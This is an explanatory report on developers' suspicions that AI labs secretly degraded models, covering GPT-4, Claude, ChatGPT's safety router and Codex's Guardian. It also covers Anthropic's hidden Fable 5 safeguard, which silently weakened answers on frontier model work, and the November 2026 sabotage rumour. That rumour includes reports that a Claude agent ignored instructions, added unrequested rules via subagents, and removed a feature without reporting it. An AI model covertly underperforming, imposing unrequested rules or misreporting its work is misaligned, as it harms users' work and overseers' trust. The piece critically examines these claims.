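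OpenAI changed its position slightly within a week of Welinder's denial. In an update to *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), it acknowledged that a new version might do worse on some tasks and advised developers to "pin" a snapshot, which means requesting it by its full name. OpenAI had announced in the June post that applications using the plain name "gpt-4" would move to the new version on 27 June. A developer who missed that post was using a different model under the same name two weeks later. Willison (2023), in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*, doubted that GPT-4 had declined but thought the lack of release notes might be "the biggest story here".

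Labs still update models without changing their names. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same API name, two months apart. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

### The winter break theory

In November and December 2023, developers complained that GPT-4 had become "lazy" and was leaving code unfinished. OpenAI wrote on X that this "certainly isn't intentional" and that it was looking into a fix, Semafor reported. One popular theory was that the model may have learned from its training text that people slow down in December and put off big projects until the new year.

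Rob Lynch, an amateur researcher, tested this through the API. He gave GPT-4 Turbo the same coding task 477 times with a system prompt that set the date in May and 477 times with the date set in December. According to his post, which Willison (2023) preserved, answers averaged 4,298 characters with the May prompt and 4,086 with the December prompt. The difference is about 5%, and chance alone would produce one that large less than once in four million tries.

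Ian Arawjo, an AI researcher, called the test flawed and could not reproduce the result with a sample of 240, as Science Times (2023) reported. TechSpot's *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled* mentions an independent reproduction without giving details. Lynch's figures allow a rough estimate of how much Arawjo's failure should count:

- Lynch's p-value corresponds to a difference of about 5.2 standard errors, so one standard error was 212 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 41 characters.
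- The spread of individual answers was then about 41 × √(477 ÷ 2) ≈ 630 characters.
- With 240 answers for each month, a real difference of 212 characters would be about 3.7 standard errors, and a test at the usual 5% threshold would detect it about 96% of the time.
- If the 240 were split between the two months, the test would detect it about 74% of the time.

The failed replication is fairly strong evidence against an effect as big as Lynch's, though not conclusive. Even a real effect would have explained the complaints poorly, because they were about programs that stopped halfway, and the effect would only have made answers 5% shorter.

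In January 2024, OpenAI released an updated GPT-4 Turbo that it described as less lazy. The Decoder noted that the company gave no details of what it had fixed. Developers never got a confirmed explanation to replace their own theories.

### Anthropic's serving bugs in 2025

In August 2025, Claude users began sharing examples of broken code and contradictory answers. Some speculated that Anthropic was throttling the model or had quietly changed it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. On 9 September, Anthropic reported two bugs in an incident log on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), and denied that it ever intentionally degraded quality because of demand. By the time it published a fuller account on 17 September, it had found a third bug.

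InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes the three bugs. A routing error sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of the model's requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. A misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted some answers as the model wrote them. The third bug, in the compiler that translates programs into instructions for a chip, affected how the system chose the next word fragment.

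The routing error would have been especially confusing to users because the routing was "sticky". Someone whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, according to an unofficial summary of Anthropic's account, *A postmortem of three recent issues*. If the system had misrouted 16% of requests independently, a person who made 20 requests would have had a 97% chance of being misrouted at least once (1 − 0.84²⁰), and nearly everyone would have had a few bad answers. With sticky routing, some people got many bad answers while their colleagues got none. The summary reports that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message over the whole period. Someone who kept getting bad answers could easily have mistaken the fault for a decision about their account.

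Anthropic's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, as Willison noted, quoting the account. The users who complained were right about the decline and noticed it before the lab could confirm it. Their theory that the lab was cutting costs fits the details less well, because inserting odd characters into answers saves no money, including in answers that API customers pay for by length.

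### Claude Code in spring 2026

Much of what developers noticed that spring came from three faults that Anthropic later found in Claude Code's default effort, record of reasoning and system prompt. At the time, developers could see only the symptoms. The most detailed complaint came on 2 April from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. According to VentureBeat, she had analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls (the model's requests to read a file, run a command and so on). She found that since February Claude had gone from reading several files before changing anything to editing almost immediately.

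Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, thanked Laurenzo but disputed her main conclusion. He said Anthropic had stopped displaying the model's reasoning, which had no effect on how much it reasoned. His point weakens any estimate of reasoning depth based on the visible text, but not the evidence from tool calls, which show what the model read before it edited. Cherny also pointed to two real changes. Since 9 February the model had set its own amount of reasoning for each task, and in early March the default effort had dropped to medium. The earliest of the three causes in Anthropic's later account dates from March, so the shift Laurenzo saw in February still lacks a full explanation, though the 9 February change is an obvious candidate.

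Other evidence was much weaker. On 12 April the operators of a benchmark called BridgeBench announced that Claude Opus 4.6's score had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, and called this proof that Anthropic had "nerfed" (weakened) the model. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, pointed out that the first run had used six tasks and the second 30. On the six tasks common to both, the score had fallen from 87.6% to 85.4%.

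Many users thought Anthropic was short of computing power. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) described recent outages, tighter usage limits and a memo in which OpenAI's revenue chief claimed that Anthropic had failed to secure enough capacity. Some users thought the company was moving computing power to Mythos, its larger, unreleased model, which Anthropic denied to Axios. Axios also raised the possibility of habituation, in which people get used to a model that once amazed them and start to mind its flaws.

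A coincidence made the shortage theory more convincing. On 26 March, Anthropic announced that, "to manage growing demand for Claude", subscribers would use up their session limits faster at peak hours. On the same day, it shipped the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning. Anthropic believes that this bug also drained usage limits faster than expected, because the system had to reprocess material it would otherwise have kept in temporary storage. Subscribers therefore saw their allowance shrink by more than the company had announced just as the model became forgetful, and rationing would have produced both effects.

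Cherny answered the charge of secret nerfing with "This is false", and a colleague denied that Anthropic degraded its models to handle demand. On 23 April the company published its account of the three faults and repeated that it never intentionally degraded its models. But it had chosen the lower effort setting to make waits much shorter, knowing from its own tests that answers would be slightly worse. The denial is true if "model" means the trained network and not the product that developers use. Twitter's denial of shadowbanning similarly depended on a narrow definition.

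The published account contradicts the idea of a secret change to the model but does not fully refute the shortage theory. Less reasoning takes less computing power, whatever the reason for the change, and Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure (*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, 2026). No public evidence shows that a shortage led to any of the three changes. Anthropic said it made the first change because long waits made the program seem frozen, which is plausible, and users would easily have noticed such waits.

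Some customers were still unhappy after the explanation. One complained on X that Anthropic had "gaslit users" and then admitted the problem on the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which made the timing look suspicious. Another doubted that everything was fixed. Nolan also reported tests by the security company Veracode, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. These results reflect badly on Claude's code in general, but they don't show a sudden decline that spring.

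### OpenAI's switch to another model in ChatGPT

The complaint about ChatGPT in September 2025 was different because users correctly identified the mechanism. They already had reason to look for one because GPT-5, released that August, used a router to choose between stronger and weaker models. Fortune (2025) reported that some users suspected OpenAI of trying to deceive them.

In late September, subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that some answers seemed to come from another model. In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a user who publishes as lex-au traced the change to "gpt-5-chat-safety", a model named in data that the app exchanged with OpenAI's servers. Paying customers accused the company of secretly giving them inferior models. One customer, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, wrote of "silent overrides"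 and called the model menu "UI theater".

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the switching on 28 September in a statement that Willison (2025) preserved. When a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, the system might pass individual messages to GPT-5 or a reasoning model. ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. This was a fallback in that it replaced the user's chosen model, but OpenAI wanted a more careful answer, not a less capable one.

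OpenAI had announced in a blog post of 2 September, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), that it would soon route some sensitive conversations to reasoning models. The news report *OpenAI to route sensitive conversations to GPT-5, introduce parental controls* quotes OpenAI as saying it would do this "regardless of which model a person first selected". The Decoder thought Turley had widened the policy from "acute distress" to any emotional topic. The original wording gave acute distress only as an example, so the policy may have been broad from the start, but a reader could easily have expected something narrower.

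The users were right that OpenAI was overriding their choice and that the app did not tell them when this happened. Whether the replacement models were "inferior" is a matter of taste, since someone who preferred GPT-4o's manner could find a more careful model worse. OpenAI probably wasn't trying to save money when it switched users to a reasoning model, which normally does more computing for each answer. Only OpenAI knows whether the dedicated safety model was cheaper to run.

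### Codex and the cyber flags

Vaughan's *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* collects complaints developers made between April and July 2026 about Codex's cyber safeguards, including its fallback to a weaker model. They reported warnings, hidden answers and account flags while maintaining their own servers or writing internal documentation. One developer reported that a false positive had blocked the vetting that would have reduced his false positives.

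Vaughan attributes the flags to words such as "token", "payload" and "authorization", which appear in both attacks and routine work. He thinks the classifier scores a session as riskier as these words accumulate. This is an operational folk theory of the kind DeVito and colleagues described. It may well be correct, and it resembles what happened to Loukides's news digest, but Vaughan based it on users' reports, not OpenAI's records.

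A separate fault in July is easier to confirm because OpenAI's statement agrees with the developers' complaint. Codex has a reviewing agent, Guardian, that checks actions before the main agent takes them. On 9 July OpenAI released a version with new instructions for Guardian, which then mistook ordinary uploads of code to a developer's own private repository for data theft. Four days later the company restored the old instructions and described the problem in its release notes as "a prompting regression".

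Most of the complaints that Vaughan lists have "false positive" in their titles. These developers assumed that the safeguard had made a mistake and reported it as a bug. By contrast, the developer on Hacker News who found GPT-5.2's name in a log that February had suspected a silent switch. A few complaints can't establish why the reactions differed, and people who file bug reports may be more likely than most to assume a bug. But a developer who gets a warning at least knows which part of the system to complain about.

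### The motives people assume

The theories differ most in the lab's supposed motive. The table leaves out theories that don't involve a motive, such as a bug, habituation or the winter break.

| Assumed motive | Where the theory arose | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving money or computing power | GPT-4 in 2023; Claude in 2025 and 2026 | Short answers and brief reasoning cost less; Anthropic tightened usage limits in March 2026 | The 2025 bugs saved nothing; both labs denied the motive |
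| Blocking rivals | Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 | Anthropic's system card described a hidden safeguard against work on competing models | It can't explain a decline in unrelated work |
| Punishing the user | Account flags in Codex | Repeated flags can reroute a whole account | The stated purpose is to stop attacks, and many flags are false positives |
| Safety | ChatGPT's router; cyber flags in Codex | OpenAI announced both | Little; users objected to the secrecy and to the errors |

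The theory that labs cut quality to save money comes up most often and is the hardest to disprove. Nearly anything that makes an answer worse by making it shorter also makes it cheaper to produce, so developers can find apparent evidence for the theory in almost any bad month. The theory does predict that a lab would cut quality for subscribers first, because a subscriber pays the same fee however long the model reasons, while an API customer pays by the amount of text. Contrary to this prediction, the 2025 bugs also affected the API. The 2026 faults affected Claude Code but not the API, which fits the theory but fits a mistake in Claude Code's own settings equally well.

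### What makes a hostile motive seem likely

Anthropic's early denials in 2026 probably did more harm than the faults. The company had trouble reproducing the complaints and took more than a week to confirm the cause of the reasoning bug once it started looking, so its staff may have believed everything they wrote. But users saw the company go from "This is false" to a list of three faults within weeks, and they couldn't tell whether it had been mistaken or had hidden what it knew. In December 2023, by contrast, OpenAI admitted that GPT-4's laziness was real before it could explain it, which left room for harmless theories such as the idea that the model was taking a winter break.

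Where a company announces a change also matters. OpenAI mentioned the 2023 switch of "gpt-4" to a new version near the end of a long post about new features, and announced the ChatGPT router in a blog post more than three weeks before users discovered it. Both times, the company could truthfully say it had told people, but that answer is irritating to customers who had no reason to read the post.

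Anthropic was more open about the lower effort setting. It listed the change in its changelog, Cherny posted about it on X, and Claude Code showed users a dialog when they opened it. Many users still complained that nobody had told them. When Claude edited a file without reading it first, they may not have thought back to a dialog about a speed setting that they had seen weeks earlier, in early March. Anthropic added more notices about the setting, but most users left it at medium.

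Developers also grow more suspicious when the lab has recently done something similar in the open. The March limits were a real case of rationing, and GPT-5's router really did choose between cheaper and more expensive models, so developers had some reason to infer a second, secret measure. But a lab's willingness to ration or switch models doesn't show that it did so in a particular bad session. A sticky routing error or a deleted record of reasoning would have felt the same to the developer.

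## What happened when Anthropic hid a safeguard in Claude Fable 5?

In June 2026, Anthropic described a secret safeguard on its own website, so developers did not have to guess at it from a run of bad answers. When the company released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, its launch post listed three subjects on which classifiers would stop the model from answering: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable model, would answer those requests instead, and Anthropic said that "Users will be informed whenever this occurs."

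The 319-page system card came out the same day. On page 13, Anthropic described a safeguard for a fourth subject, "frontier LLM development" (work on the most advanced large language models), which the launch post had left out. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) quotes the passage in full. Anthropic's examples were software for pretraining (the long first stage of training), systems that spread training over many computers, and the design of chips for machine learning. Fable 5 would answer these requests itself instead of handing them to another model, but it would answer less effectively and without notifying the user.

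### Three ways to weaken an answer

Anthropic named prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning as examples of its methods, but didn't say which it had chosen. If a developer asked how to train a large model on 10,000 chips at once, the lab might modify the prompt by adding an instruction to keep the answer general. The developer's own log wouldn't show that instruction, because it contains only what he sent.

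To make a steering vector, a lab can record the numbers that one layer (processing stage) of the model produces for two sets of answers to the same questions, say expert answers and superficial ones, and subtract the first average from the second. The result, v, points from "expert" towards "superficial". When a flagged request arrives, the lab adds a multiple of v to the layer's usual numbers, h:

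h′ = h + αv

A larger α pushes the answer further in that direction, and a very large one makes the model incoherent.

In one common version of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the lab leaves a large table of weights unchanged, trains two thin tables, and adds their product to the large one. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16,777,216 numbers. Two thin tables of 4,096 × 8 and 8 × 4,096 together hold 65,536, about 0.4% as many. An add-on this small takes little storage compared with the full model, and the lab can apply it only to requests where it wants to weaken the model's answers.

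None of the three methods leaves the traces a fallback does. In the revised card, Anthropic describes the first version as "runtime modification", meaning it changed the model during use rather than limiting it in training. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and what the company calls apparent distress in the model. By Anthropic's own measurements, the version it launched did not increase apparent distress.

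The original passage gave no figure for how much worse the answers would be. Anthropic expected the model to be less effective but otherwise behave much the same, and added that "Claude will still respond helpfully to user requests." A developer could take this to mean that the advice would be slightly less expert, or that it would be useless but friendly in tone.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic wrote in the card that recent models could speed up their own development. It worried about helping other companies build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical limit would also work against people who ignore the terms.

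Anthropic explained why it had hidden the limit only when it apologised, in a post on its developer account that Willison (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. The reason was partly about the release date. People can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so the lab has to make it robust before release, which takes time. Anthropic said it could aim an invisible one more narrowly and ship it quickly "with very few false positives".

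### The arithmetic of 0.03%

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. For every 100 million requests, that gives:

- Requests that the safeguard weakens: 0.03% of 100,000,000 = 30,000
- Requests that it leaves alone: 99,970,000, or 99.97%

Nothing marked the 30,000, so no user could rule out being among them. The safeguard targeted three requests in 10,000, but anyone who got a bad answer had reason to suspect the safeguard had caused it.

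How much doubt was reasonable depended on the user's work. Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of ordinary answers and all weakened answers are bad. Then 100 million requests would produce about 5 million ordinary bad answers and 30,000 weakened ones, so the safeguard would explain only about 0.6% of all bad answers.

Weakened answers would be much more common inside the organisations that Anthropic was targeting. If those organisations make up 0.1% of customers, send 0.1% of the traffic (100,000 requests) and receive all 30,000 weakened answers, then 30% of their requests get a weakened answer.

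- Share of their requests that the safeguard weakens: 30,000 ÷ 100,000 = 30%
- Ordinary bad answers among the rest: 5% of 70,000 = 3,500
- Share of their bad answers that the safeguard explains: 30,000 ÷ 33,500 ≈ 90%

Companies that build language models probably send more requests than the average customer, which would lower both percentages. Even so, a marketing agency could have safely ignored the safeguard, while a rival lab would have been right to blame the safeguard for most of its problems. A developer who trains small models for an ordinary product would have a harder time judging, because he doesn't know which group the classifier would put him in.

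### What the critics objected to

Jonathon Ready runs a small travel app and had trained some of its search components himself. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, published on launch day, Ready (2026) pointed out that startups now routinely train and adapt models, work that only AI labs used to do. If Claude gave him poor advice about one of his components, he couldn't tell whether the model had made a mistake, the problem had no solution, or a hidden policy had affected the answer. Willison (2026) linked to the post the next day under the same title and objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research its maker disliked.

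Many critics thought the secrecy was a kind of deception. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model which becomes less intelligent without telling him is "categorically misaligned". AI safety researchers normally call a model "misaligned" when it has bad goals of its own. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* draws the same comparison more carefully. To the user, a model that the lab has weakened looks like a scheming model, one that pretends to help while holding back. But here the critics were accusing the lab of sabotage, and nothing had gone wrong with the model's own goals.

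A refusal at least lets a developer take the work elsewhere. If they get a weakened answer that looks like the model's best effort, they may pay for it, build on it and spend days looking for a bug in their own code.

Secrecy also threatened the value of researchers' measurements. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics worried that academics could no longer benchmark the model. Results in the card illustrate the difference a notice makes. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding tasks, Anthropic reported 88.0% for Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, and 84.3% for Fable 5. It also reported that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials hit a safeguard and continued on Opus 4.8. Readers can therefore see a likely reason for the gap, and anyone who repeats the test can exclude those trials.

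A hidden safeguard leaves no such count. Anyone testing how well Fable 5 could help train a language model would have measured the model and the safeguard together, with no way to separate them. This was the ability Anthropic was worried about, so outsiders had good reason to want an independent measurement. Anthropic let METR, which evaluates AI models, test an early copy of Mythos 5 before release, but a university group with an ordinary account had no comparable access.

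The safeguard could also hinder safety work, because research on how models work internally, or on how to train them to behave well, uses many of the same tools as building them. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* reports that its writer asked friends in the field whether their projects would trigger the safeguard. Almost none could tell, and they hesitated to use Fable 5 at all. This is anecdotal, but it shows how a safeguard can deter people from using a model even if it never acts on their requests.

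False positives are harder to correct when nobody can see them. Fable 5's visible safeguards made many mistakes that week. One safeguard downgraded the question "What is protein?" when the writer at Understanding AI asked it on Wednesday, but the same question got a normal answer by the time the writer's article came out. Whether or not a complaint led to that change, users could see the error and report it. They couldn't have reported a hidden safeguard's errors in the same way, so Anthropic would have had less information for improving it. Outsiders would also have struggled to notice if the company later widened the safeguard's scope.

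Other complaints were about the restriction itself and would have applied equally if it had been visible. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was letting itself use the best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. He said this would increase the imbalance of power without stopping the frontier from advancing (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, thought the policy greatly strengthened the argument that labs use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Will Brown of the startup Prime Intellect said it felt as though Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research (The Decoder, *Claude Fable 5*).

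Howard's argument is strong against the general aim of slowing AI down, since Anthropic did not propose to stop using its own model. It is weaker against the narrower aim of not helping companies with poorer safeguards. That aim is coherent, but it requires people to accept Anthropic's judgement that its own safeguards are better, and Anthropic gains commercially from that judgement.

### The case for the measure

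The best point in Anthropic's favour is that it disclosed the policy and hid only its application to each request. On the day of release, before anyone had complained, the company published the subjects covered, the kinds of method and the estimated scale in its system card. A lab that wanted to weaken its rivals' work without getting caught would be unlikely to have done that.

The launch post weakens this defence. In it, Anthropic listed "the areas covered by the classifiers" and promised notice whenever the classifiers acted. Both statements were accurate for the three subjects listed. But far more people read a launch post than page 13 of a system card, and someone who read only the post would have concluded that users were always told when a safeguard limited Fable 5.

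Anthropic could also reasonably refuse to help its competitors. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered that refusal fully legitimate, even if the motive was partly commercial, but called hiding it a serious mistake. A hidden refusal leaves customers thinking the business has accepted the job. The terms of service also don't make clear who counts as a competitor. The consumer version forbids the development of competing products, "including to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". On a broad reading, that could cover Ready's search components.

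The hidden version may also have interfered with fewer innocent people. Anthropic said it had few false positives, and Goldman quotes a spokesperson warning that users might see more of them as the company refined the visible classifiers. Soon after the change, a commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* reported being downgraded to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in someone else's machine-learning paper. The commenter thought the work was good and would not have noticed the switch without being told. So making the safeguard visible probably made things worse for some users. But only Anthropic could check its claim about the hidden version's false positives, because the people affected didn't know about them.

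If hiding a safeguard makes it harder to defeat, Anthropic should also have wanted to hide the ones against cyberattacks and biological weapons, where a failure could be much worse. The company's later explanation suggests why it didn't. It had worked on classifiers for weapons and hacking for some time and could let people probe them, but the safeguard for AI development was new and it wanted to release the model soon, so it may have used secrecy to make up for a lack of preparation.

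### The reversal

Anthropic backed down late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff," it told Wired, and it apologised for "not getting the balance right". Flagged requests on frontier LLM development would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice every time, as flagged requests on the other subjects already did. API refusals would include a reason. On 11 June, Anthropic rewrote the relevant parts of the system card and listed the changes at the front, but kept its account of the prototypes' effects on the model.

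Anthropic suspended all access to Fable 5 on 12 June after a US government directive on export controls, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. It later restored access. The hidden safeguard could therefore have affected answers for about three days at most.

Anthropic kept the restriction itself. Its revised card gives the same three examples of forbidden work and says that the classifiers "should not impact the vast majority of AI development or research". A spokesperson also gave a reason that was not in the original passage. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to erode the American lead in advanced chips, for example by optimising their own chips. This reason fits the card's mention of chip design, but Anthropic gave it after two days of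 criticism, and someone who already suspected a commercial motive could easily have taken it for an excuse.

The change fully resolved only some of the complaints. A developer could now see when the safeguard acted, report a mistake and leave the affected trials out of a benchmark. Rivals and open-model researchers still couldn't use Fable 5 for the work Anthropic had ruled out. Willison welcomed the notice but wanted the company to drop this category of refusals entirely. In a note at the top of his Interconnects article, Lambert praised the quick response but said it did not fully repair the broken trust. The remaining distrust is understandable, because a notice only helps developers who believe the lab will always send it. After June, they knew that Anthropic could weaken answers invisibly and had once been willing to do so.

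### Errors in the coverage

Much of the reporting misdescribed the safeguard in the system card, most often as a secret switch of models. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* describes Fable 5 as quietly rerouting requests to a lesser model, and Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that the program would "default to a less capable model". But the system card originally said, "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model." The rerouting to Opus 4.8 came later, with a notice, as the remedy. The difference matters to developers because they might see a model switch in a log but would not see the June safeguard there.

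Engadget also reported that researchers had noticed the model's odd behaviour and that its documentation did not disclose the restriction, but the outcry began with people who had read the documentation. The article cites no test in which anyone caught Fable 5 weakening an answer.

Abstract3D's *In the Hands of the Classifier* (2026) makes a more serious error. The essay claims that the model would in some cases "intentionally introduce errors", but the wording it then quotes from the system card is "limit effectiveness". A weaker answer may well contain more mistakes, as a less experienced programmer's code does. Planting a bug is different because the model would deliberately get something wrong that it could have got right. Anthropic's description doesn't mention this. Because the company never published the details of its methods, outsiders can't rule out that a weakened answer contained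 such a bug, but the essay offers no evidence that one did.

Some reports misstated the safeguard's purpose. WinBuzzer (2026) called it a measure against distillation, but Anthropic had handled distillation visibly from the start. Futurism said the company wanted to stop Fable 5 from improving itself. The confusion is understandable, since the card did mention models that speed up their own development, but Anthropic's stated worry was about other developers.

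Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee and one of the critics, made a similar slip. In a post that Goldman quotes, he joked about a model that refuses to help with AI for cancer and becomes "a bit dumb" at the AI part of Alzheimer's research. The biology safeguard did block a great deal of medical work, but it did so openly. If the classifier worked as Anthropic described, the hidden safeguard should not have affected work on an AI tool for studying Alzheimer's, because such a tool would not normally be a frontier language model.

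The estimate of scale also changed as people repeated it. Ready wrote that the safeguards affected 0.03% of developers, but Anthropic's figure was a share of traffic. The 30,000 requests in the example above could come from 30,000 people or from a few dozen busy teams, and the second is more likely, judging by Anthropic's figure for organisations.

The last of these errors came on 27 November, in the same month that a new rumour of sabotage spread. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* presented the hidden safeguard as though it were still in use. The article called the interventions "undisclosed" and cited the 9 June system card, although Anthropic had removed the passage more than five months earlier.

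## How did the rumour that Claude sabotages research spread in November 2026?

On 24 November 2026, a startup founder on X accused Claude of sabotaging research, and within five days news sites in at least four languages had reported the accusation. Psychologists who study rumours define them as unverified information that people pass on, so a rumour can turn out to be true. This one drew on two real decisions by Anthropic: the safeguard it had hidden in June, and a limit on Claude's research skills that it had announced two weeks before the accusation.

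### What Anthropic announced with Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Its launch post, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), opens by presenting them as models for "the most daunting technical challenges". *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes a later passage on AI research, in which Anthropic says it deliberately held back Fable 5.2's progress during training in the kinds of research that would do most to accelerate AI. Its two examples are optimising kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on AI chips, and improving the architecture of large language models. In these areas, Fable 5.2 performs "at about the level of Opus 5.5", another Anthropic model.

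Anthropic added that the limit had not affected agentic coding, hardware development or traditional machine-learning research, and that it did not alter the model's skills while customers were using it. Requests on a few topics, such as kernels for certain unusual chips, would go to the older Opus 5 with a notice. When Anthropic blocks an API request for this reason, the API returns the category "frontier_llm". *Claude als Saboteur?* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that, according to a warning in Anthropic's documentation, harmless machine-learning work can also trigger this block.

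So a developer who asked Fable 5.2 for a faster kernel would normally get its best attempt, but that attempt would be about as good as Opus 5.5's. Cornelißen thinks the limit's boundary is blurred, and that Anthropic cannot rule out effects on work users consider ordinary. For example, someone who wants to train a small image model faster is doing traditional machine learning but may need some of the same skills as a kernel engineer.

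### The accusations

Pietro Schirano, who runs the startup MagicPath and once worked for Anthropic as a contractor, wrote on 24 November that if people use Claude models for research, "they'll try to sabotage the work at every stage". Pearl (2026) explains in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* that he meant machine-learning research. Schirano had built a skill called "DoNotSabotage" that redirected work meant for Claude to OpenAI's Astra or Google's Gemini Neon. He also wrote that Claude would admit "it was a mistake" but never explain.

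Schirano's post mentions two observations, that research work had gone wrong and that Claude had apologised for it. The ideas that the model was trying to ruin the work and that the lab was to blame are inferences, though Schirano wanted Anthropic "held accountable". The post had nearly 3 million views by 28 November, according to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026).

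Many users replied that the same thing had happened to them. On Reddit, one wrote that "something engineered into the models" refused to make things that could compete with Claude. The number of these replies is weaker evidence than it looks, because when so many people see a post, some will have matching stories by chance. If, to use invented numbers, a million people saw the post, 1% of them train models with Claude, and 5% of those had recently had a run fail for no obvious reason, then 500 people would have a matching story.

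- People who train models with Claude: 1% of 1,000,000 = 10,000
- Those with a puzzling failure: 5% of 10,000 = 500

If one in ten of these people replied, Schirano would get 50 stories that matched his own, even if Claude had never sabotaged anything.

The most influential of the later reports was by a developer of AI pixel-art tools who posts as Astropulse. He wrote that he had been sceptical and had tested the claim on his own project. His post, published on the evening of 26 November in America (27 November in Europe), compared images from two models trained on his own artwork. He had built one with Claude's help and trained it for 24,000 steps, and the other with Gemini Neon's help and trained it for only 4,000. The second model's images looked better. A discussion of the post on Hacker News received more than 660 points.

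Astropulse also reported specific problems in the code, according to *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网. He had told Claude not to freeze the text conditioning, the part of the system that lets a caption guide the image, but Claude had frozen it. Claude had also failed to store the numerical versions of the captions, so the program computed them again at every step. The program also repeated "gradient accumulation" four to six times per step. This process adds up corrections from several batches of images before adjusting the model.

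In a follow-up, he wrote that Gemini Neon had audited his other projects and found that Claude had "spiked every codebase it touched". He said that removing Claude's changes made a finished model generate output 1.6 times faster. Another person with access to his files could check the poor images, the faults in the code and the speed-up. But "spiked" implies deliberate damage, which a speed measurement can't establish.

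Jake Kozloski, founder of the dating service Keeper AI, took the accusation beyond machine-learning research on 27 November. He wrote that Claude had "silently added rules to ignore users' explicit skin-tone preferences" and deliberately ruined a model for estimating users' IQ. He then published extracts from his company's Claude and Slack logs. If his account of them is accurate, an engineer asked for a feature that would match users by race and skin colour, and the agent agreed to add it but later removed it without reporting the removal.

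Of all the accusers, Kozloski had the most direct evidence that Claude had acted against an instruction. He went further, claiming that the model had made up its own moral rules and passed them off through its subagents, the helper programs that handle parts of a task. He also accused Anthropic of secretly imposing its ideology on paying customers, but logs of what an agent did can't establish what its maker intended. Much of the public response was about the product itself. One user on X summed up the complaint as "Claude is preventing me from vibecoding a race and iq based dating app".

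Only one of the reports, *Developers Accuse Claude of Quietly Sabotaging Their Research* (Faisal, 2026), mentions Tim Sweeney, the chief executive of Epic Games. He reportedly replied to Astropulse's comparison by calling the behaviour "terrible" and saying it had interrupted his research in set theory. He later clarified that he was criticising Anthropic's anti-distillation feature. The interruption he described therefore came from a different safeguard, but anyone who saw only his first reply would have counted him as another witness to sabotage.

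### How an old document joined the story

As these complaints spread, other users posted excerpts from the original Fable 5 system card, in which Anthropic had said in June that it would limit some AI research without telling the user. A well-known X account, BeffJezos, helped spread a claim based on such excerpts. The excerpts were genuine, but Anthropic had long since withdrawn the policy. Readers could easily miss this in a screenshot, because "Fable 5" and "Fable 5.2" look almost alike and a cropped image may not include a date.

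| Measure | When it acts | What the developer sees | In force in late November 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's hidden safeguard | On each flagged request | Nothing | No |
| Fable 5.2's training-time limit | All the time, as part of the model | No sign on any one answer; Anthropic announced it at launch | Yes |
| Fable 5.2's fallback to Opus 5 | On requests about a few topics | A notice | Yes |

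People combined the first two rows. They took the secrecy from the June card, an active limit from the November launch post, and the harm from a failed training run. All three were real, but together they don't show that a hidden safeguard was ruining people's work in November.

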